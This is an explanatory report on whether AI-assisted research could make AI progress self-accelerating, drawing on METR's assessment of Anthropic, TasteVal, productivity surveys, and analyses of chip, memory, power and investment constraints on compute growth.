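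| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 9 times the staff | AI labour equal to 99 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
| 75% | 8.4× | 23× | 35× |
| 90% | 10× | 68× | 367× |
| 100% | 10× | 100× | No limit |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it cheaper soon stops helping, because people still have to do the rest. If the supply of AI labour is fixed, enabling AI to do more tasks soon stops helping too, because the same labour has to cover more work. In this model, acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough.

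Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both have to exceed one. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, which in natural logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

The return for capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody outside the laboratories has a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories but has published only summary figures. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. These figures imply that the maximum research output with unlimited AI labour grows at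 a rate of about 3 a year. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of research staff gives a return of 3.45.

This method assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, and that software tests are representative of AI research. But the return for capability would be below one only if the estimate were more than three times too high, while the estimated return for efficiency is barely above one.

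Tadepalli then randomly drew values for six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws. Only the return for capability exceeded one in 37 percent, only the return for efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent.

He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. It depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, much of which comes from a time when AI did little of the research. When an estimate is close to the threshold and has a wide margin of error, roughly half of the draws fall on each side, so the figure mainly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency growth. The acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Estimates of that growth from Tadepalli's four sources range from 0.09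 to 1.17 a year, which would give returns of 0.1 to 1.4.

The model also leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of it could stop the acceleration. It assumes that people always have to do some of the tasks, and it treats better-than-human judgement about what to research as only an efficiency gain on that task. Relaxing those two assumptions could make an acceleration more likely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

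The best direct evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided free use of its models but did not pay METR. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

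METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes these conclusions at length. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

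The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

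METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Progress in algorithms and data must therefore have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to tenfold. If compute kept growing at that rate, algorithmic progress would have had to become 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

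METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress would have become about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few contributions entirely on its own.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's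 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic had earlier described the speed-up more cautiously. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

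The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, thezvi reports. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on observed effects of current ones. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, so a company can meet it while p is still below one.

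### Choosing better experiments

Writing code faster helps less if researchers run the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The tasks included selecting training data and training small language models. In every test, the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so a model could not score higher by programming better. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

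Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached a given score in less than half the computing time. On average, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

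By this measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better series of experiments can reach an expert's final score many hours earlier. Recent models therefore save much more compute than older ones without a matching improvement in their final scores.

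Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's estimate of the probability that better research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They describe this substitution as naive. It assumes that rapid improvement seen over less than a year will continue, and that results from eight tasks with quick feedback apply to frontier research. TasteVal doesn't test decisions that involve larger experiments or choosing which problem to study, though many important research decisions do.

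### Reported speed-ups

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than METR's estimate for Anthropic as a whole. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

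Even if the twelvefold figure were right, the overall effect could be much smaller. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and experiment compute stays the same, 12 times the labour raises research effort only 2.3-fold.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

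Technical workers in a wider survey gave lower figures. They typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR expected the speed figures to overstate the gain in value and had tentative reasons to doubt the size of both gains.

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is little evidence about current models. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reports, including the fourfold figure in Cunningham and colleagues'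 calculation. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and also objected to the survey's sample size and framing.

### Whether compute holds the loop back

The main objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that AI systems doing research still need chips for experiments. If more research labour can't easily make up for a lack of experiment compute, a fixed supply of chips would limit the acceleration. A shortage of training compute could also weaken it, because AI systems might discover methods whose benefits depend on large-scale training, and the developer could not fully use them.

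TasteVal suggests one reply, that AI can get more out of the same experiments. If experiment compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort, using it 2.3 times as efficiently raises effort about 1.7-fold. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments that ran one after another on a single chip, which let a researcher learn from each result before choosing the next, so their figure may not apply to a laboratory that runs thousands at once. Better experiments also can't replace the compute needed for a large final training run.

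METR offers more direct evidence. It saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

Another reply is that compute can grow. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which developers can spend on chips for training models, doing experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback loop adds to the algorithmic one, so progress could accelerate even if neither loop was strong enough alone. However, they expect the economic loop to work more slowly than the algorithmic one. It depends on electricity, capital and public consent, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least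 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Anthropic's faster progress does not settle the dispute, because it happened while the company's supply of chips was still growing.

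## Whether other factors can make up for slower chips

Faster chips have contributed less to AI progress than larger clusters or better algorithms, so progress might continue even if chips stopped improving. The argument for this has four premises:

- Gains per chip are slowing.
- AI progress depends on effective compute, whichever factor supplies it.
- The other factors can grow faster than they do now.
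- They can do so without the chip improvements they would replace.

So far the slowdown is mostly a forecast. Transistors are improving slowly, but since 2023 performance per dollar has grown faster than its long-run average. The link between capability and effective compute holds roughly, though less exactly when a method's benefit grows with the amount of compute. The main dispute is whether the other factors can speed up, and whether they can do so on their own.

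### The size of the gap

Epoch AI estimates that since 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown each year by a factor of 1.41 from faster chips, 1.69 from more chips and 1.53 from longer training. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 10.9-fold a year (1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 × 3). The table shows how fast effective compute would grow if chip speed, training time or both stopped increasing, and how fast one other factor would have to grow to restore the original rate.

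| What stops growing | Effective compute with no offset | Growth needed in number of chips | Or growth needed in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9× | 1.69× | 3.0× |
| Chip speed | 7.8× | 2.4× | 4.2× |
| Training time | 7.2× | 2.6× | 4.6× |
| Both | 5.1× | 3.65× | 6.5× |

If chips stopped getting faster, 86 percent of the former pace would remain on a logarithmic scale. This is an extreme case, since chips would probably still improve somewhat in any real slowdown. The bottom row may still matter soon, because training runs are already close to the length at which waiting for better chips and algorithms becomes worthwhile.

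The gap left by slower chips is easier to fill if algorithms are improving faster than threefold a year. At a threefold yearly gain, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would have to rise by 31 percent to replace the missing gains in chip speed. At a tenfold yearly gain, it would have to rise by 15 percent, which would make the yearly gain 14-fold.

### When algorithms slow down too

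The table treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, but if compute grew more slowly, researchers could run fewer experiments and would gain less from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

If experiment compute grows as fast as training compute, then without faster chips both grow 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.65-fold, which is 73 percent of the former pace. The next table shows what happens if some share of algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion. The last column shows, in logarithms, how much faster algorithms would have to improve than they otherwise would to reach the 4.2-fold gain that fills the gap.

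| Share of algorithmic progress tied to compute growth | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 7.8× | 1.31× |
| Two thirds | 2.5× | 6.4× | 1.60× |
| All | 2.2× | 5.8× | 1.79× |

Hiring could hardly make up for slower chips if compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort, which is Ho and Whitfill's central estimate. Research effort would have to make up for the lost training compute, a factor of 1.41 a year, and for the lost experiment compute, a factor of 1.41^(2/3). If the returns to research are one and labour has a weight of one third, the yearly growth factor of labour must be multiplied by 1.41^5, or about 5.6. A laboratory that had been doubling its research staff every year would have to expand it elevenfold each year.

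Research labour from AI agents might grow that fast. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But spending on agents is a poor measure of research labour, and the calculation assumes that labour can replace experiment compute fairly easily.

Adding chips is a simpler solution because it restores the compute for both training and experiments. The number of chips has to grow 2.4-fold a year, regardless of how much progress in algorithms depends on compute. But the developer needs that growth in all the chips it uses for research as well as those it uses for its largest training run.

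### What flat performance per dollar would cost

Even if chips stop getting faster, they can still get cheaper, so a developer can buy more of them with the same budget. If performance per dollar also stops improving, the developer has to spend twice as much to double compute.

The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown at that same rate since 2024. The exact match is partly luck, because capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary servers.

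If performance per dollar stopped improving, the same growth in budgets would raise purchases of computing capacity only 1.7-fold a year. To maintain 2.5-fold growth in purchases, companies would have to increase spending 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026. If it then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $1.9 trillion in 2027 and $4.8 trillion in 2028, and the 2028 figure would be more than 4 percent of world output. At 70 percent growth a year, it would reach $2.2 trillion in 2028.

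Even with better chips, computing power is hard to keep increasing at the present pace. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers could no longer outgrow the rest of the industry, continuing at that pace would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. That spending will perhaps be $1 trillion in 2027, and it could keep growing that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

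For now, developers can pay for more compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

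The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. A lender may fund one year of such growth because it expects revenue to follow, but making up for chips that had stopped improving would require that growth every year.

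Developers also rent much of their compute, so their costs depend on supply and demand as well as on chip design. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year. Epoch AI uses 30 percent as the usual yearly improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness, so for a developer paying the higher price, the shortage roughly cancelled a year of that improvement.

### How fast the supply of chips can grow

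The 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity is lower than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold (90 percent confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1). But the earlier estimate starts in 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips are counted.

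Better chips account for part of the 2.5-fold growth. Dividing by 1.41, the yearly improvement in chips, suggests that the number of chips sold grows roughly 1.8-fold a year. If chip speed stood still, the largest runs would need 2.4-fold growth in the number of chips they use, so they would have to use a rising share of the world's chips. If they started at 2 percent and the supply of chips kept growing 1.8-fold a year, their share would reach 20 percent after about eight years, or about three years if training time also stopped growing.

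Developers have already been relying on a rising share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. It gives a hypothetical example in which two companies with a combined 20 percent quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80 percent within five years, after which their compute can grow little faster than the industry's.

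Making more AI chips requires processor dies made with an advanced process, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that connects the two. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. They could get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. If AI's use of dies grew 2.4-fold a year and supply stayed the same, AI would be using the entire supply after about two and a half years.

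Memory allows much less flexibility. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when memory took its place. The three memory manufacturers have sold nearly all they can make, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. A developer that makes up for slower chips by buying more of them would compete for the same memory.

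Chip supply can still grow quickly when a manufacturer expands, even while memory is scarce. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled. About 70 percent of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from shipping more chips and the rest from a shift to more powerful ones. These figures cover one good quarter for one supplier, so they are weak evidence about the whole market.

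### Power and construction

The energy efficiency of chips matters here as much as their speed. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If each watt had provided no more computation than before, the same growth in computing power would have taken 16 times the electricity instead of about nine times.

OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Epoch AI estimates up-front costs of $38 billion per gigawatt, so going from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. The cloud companies that own the sites would pay much of that. The world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

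Larger expansions also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these typical times between a decision to invest and usable compute:

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
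| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these figures, the article estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars at once, so they fund expansion in stages and check the returns on each before paying for the next. Longer projects make each stage slower. On the earlier trend, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the article expects the delays to push this back to about 2035.

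Construction has since gone faster than the article projected. It projected that OpenAI's stock of compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year in dollars, but OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, to $50 billion. The article also dated Meta's Hyperion site to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects that by January 2028 the site will be far larger than today's largest known data centre. Developers can shorten some waits by seeking permits early or by paying more, as xAI did to build its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Building new chip factories is harder to speed up, but it becomes the limit only at a scale the industry is just approaching.

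Progress would slow but not stop if chips stopped improving and yearly purchases of compute stopped growing. Suppose those purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then levelled off. If developers kept their old chips running, the total stock of compute would still grow 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

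The most detailed forecast of what a slowdown would do comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from the observation that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and training have both grown exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, A algorithmic efficiency, T training compute and E experiment compute. The second equation is the usual model of research, but with experiment compute as the only input. Steady growth in E therefore makes A grow λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, then

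growth rate of Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Algorithms cannot fill the gap, because their progress halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, or 95 percent after adjusting for how each model's compute was divided between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell slightly below the line.

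This test supports the first equation but does not test the second, which is the one that rules out an offset. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about experiment compute is contestable. They also checked a case in which human researchers contribute and staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that case, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The check does not include AI systems as researchers.

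From the same data, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and γ is 0.454, algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute. In the model, however, all of that algorithmic progress came from growing experiment compute, so it could not continue at the same pace without that growth.

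The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept to its old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. A one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability would come only two years late, or seven years late if returns to compute diminish as the largest models' results suggest.

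These delays come entirely from slower growth in spending, because the forecast assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Slower chips would add to the delays. If chip speed stopped contributing to the compute growth in the first table and nothing replaced it, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine and a half months in the model, and five more doublings would take four years instead of three.

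### Evidence that progress can outrun compute

The relationship between time horizons and compute has changed. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that time horizons doubled about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as before, although compute had not started growing faster. The post estimates that after two years at that pace, time horizons were about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such an acceleration can last only if compute grows faster too.

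The post attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of training compute, so developers could expand it very quickly without buying chips any faster. This can make up for slower chips only until reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training compute. For this reason, the post's author expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. However, METR found that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been faster than before.

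AI's help with research, which METR considers the main cause of that acceleration, is the best reason to expect other factors to offset slower chips more than past trends suggest, because AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. Forethought also argues that there is a good chance that limited compute would not stop AI systems from accelerating software progress. But these systems need chips too, so if the supply grows slowly, a laboratory can run more AI researchers only by making them more efficient or by taking chips from experiments, training and customers.

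METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that greater investment in algorithms will make up for part of the loss.

Growth in cluster size has also been almost fast enough to make up for slower chips. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If faster chips contributed a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips at the largest site grew about 2.3-fold a year, just below the 2.4 in the first table. Developers can therefore build at roughly the necessary speed. But chips were becoming cheaper for a given performance during this period, so this growth doesn't show that developers could pay for the same expansion if performance per dollar stayed flat.

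### How an earlier forecast turned out

In *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for the slowdown they expected in compute growth. The compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser expected this trend to break within two or three years because of cost, a shortage of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

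They calculated that if the trend continued at constant prices, one training run would cost more than the United States' yearly output by June 2026. The trend did break. It implied a run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021 and more than 4 × 10^29 by mid-2025, but the largest known run of 2025 used about a thousandth of the mid-2025 figure. The training compute of frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

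Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about coordinating processors. They reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split language-model training across many more processors. At the time, a 530-billion-parameter model used 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI later trained GPT-4.5 on an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Lohn and Musser also expected researchers to turn from ever larger general models towards specific applications, but leading developers kept making their general models larger.

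Whether algorithms made up for the slower growth in compute depends on which estimate of efficiency gains is right. Lohn and Musser's figures for image classification imply that efficiency rose 1.7-fold a year. When training compute was growing 11.5-fold a year, that meant effective compute grew nearly 20-fold. After growth in training compute slowed to 4.8-fold a year, efficiency would have had to rise 4.1-fold a year to keep effective compute growing as fast. The common estimate of threefold is below that, while Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold is above it. The comparison is rough because the older efficiency figure comes from image recognition and the newer ones from language models.

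Growth in compute slowed, as the forecast predicted, but progress in capability did not obviously slow with it. Time horizons grew steadily from 2019 and then accelerated.

Chip improvements matter more when total compute is growing slowly. In the same calculations, if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, or grown 1.41-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would have passed the country's yearly output in May 2027, only 11 months later than with no improvement. The delay was short because cheaper computing supplied just 14 percent of an 11.5-fold yearly growth in compute. At the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing capacity, the same improvement would supply 38 percent. If spending stops growing, developers will be able to buy more compute each year only if performance per dollar improves.
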